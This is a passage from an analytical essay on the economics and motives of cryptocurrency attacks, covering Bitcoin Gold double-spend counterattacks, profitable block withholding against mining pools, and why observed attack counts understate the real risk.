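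Retaliation was probably cheap enough to make financial sense. In Moroz and colleagues' formula, the net cost of an attack is the value of the block rewards it collects, multiplied by the sum of the fractional rise in the rental price of mining power and the fractional fall in the coin's price. Bitcoin Gold paid 12.5 coins a block at the time, so a 15-block attack would collect about $1,875 in rewards if a coin was worth about $10. Even if the attacker's demand doubled the rental price and the coin lost a tenth of its value, the attack would cost only about $2,100, compared with an average of $15,000 at stake in each of the eight moves.

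Both an angry victim and one who wanted only the money back would have counterattacked on those terms, so the counterattacks don't show a punitive motive. Evidence of one would be a victim who kept fighting after it stopped being profitable, as the buyers in the Melbourne experiment did when they paid to hurt sellers they would never meet again. The records suggest that somebody misjudged the situation. In the model, a thief who expects a determined defender never attacks, but on Bitcoin Gold someone apparently attacked, lost the coins and tried again. The thief may not have believed that the victim would keep fighting. The same person could also have been on both sides, testing the software.

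### Motives and missing cases

A profitable attack can easily look like sabotage, as a dispute over another attack on Eligius shows. In 2014, the pool lost about 300 bitcoins to block withholding, in which a miner collects pay for helping the pool but throws away any complete block it finds. The pool reported that the attacker gained no direct benefit. *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency* (2014) argued that the attack could be profitable and had probably been run for profit.

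The profit comes from the attacker's other machines. Suppose a miner has 20 percent of all mining power and uses a quarter of it to withhold blocks in a pool whose honest members have 30 percent. The network finds fewer blocks, so the software eventually lowers the mining difficulty. The miner's remaining 15 percent then earns 15.8 percent of all rewards, and its pay from the pool adds 4.5 percent, for a total of 20.3 percent. An observer who saw only the pool would see no reason for the miner to withhold blocks. Lee and Kim faced a similar problem with Qubic's losses on Monero.

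Other attacks may never become public. In May 2019, after hackers stole about $40 million in bitcoin from the exchange Binance, its chief executive considered recruiting large mining pools to reverse the theft. He dropped the idea, and outsiders know about it only because he mentioned it. A government that considered sabotage and decided against it would have less reason to tell anyone. Mirkin and colleagues describe an attack that discourages other miners from working, and argue that a state could carry it out through a server with no visible link to its operator. People would see the disruption but might not learn who caused it or why.

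The attacks that researchers find are also a poor basis for estimating how common attacks are. The Reorg Tracker recorded 18 double-spend attacks on four currencies between July 2019 and February 2020. Its operators chose the 20 currencies it watched partly because they seemed vulnerable, so the fraction attacked, one fifth, does not generalise to all cryptocurrencies. Six of the 18 attacks appear to be the work of one attacker against one victim. Two others reversed payments worth only $30 and $10, which suggests that the attackers were testing something or had a purpose that can't be inferred from the payments.

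Bitcoin has gone 18 years without a successful majority attack, but this is weak evidence that the yearly risk is low. Even with a constant risk of 15 percent a year, there would have been about a 5 percent chance of seeing no successful attack in that time. The risk has almost certainly changed, because attacks have become far more expensive, while the number of people with something to gain from Bitcoin's collapse has probably grown.
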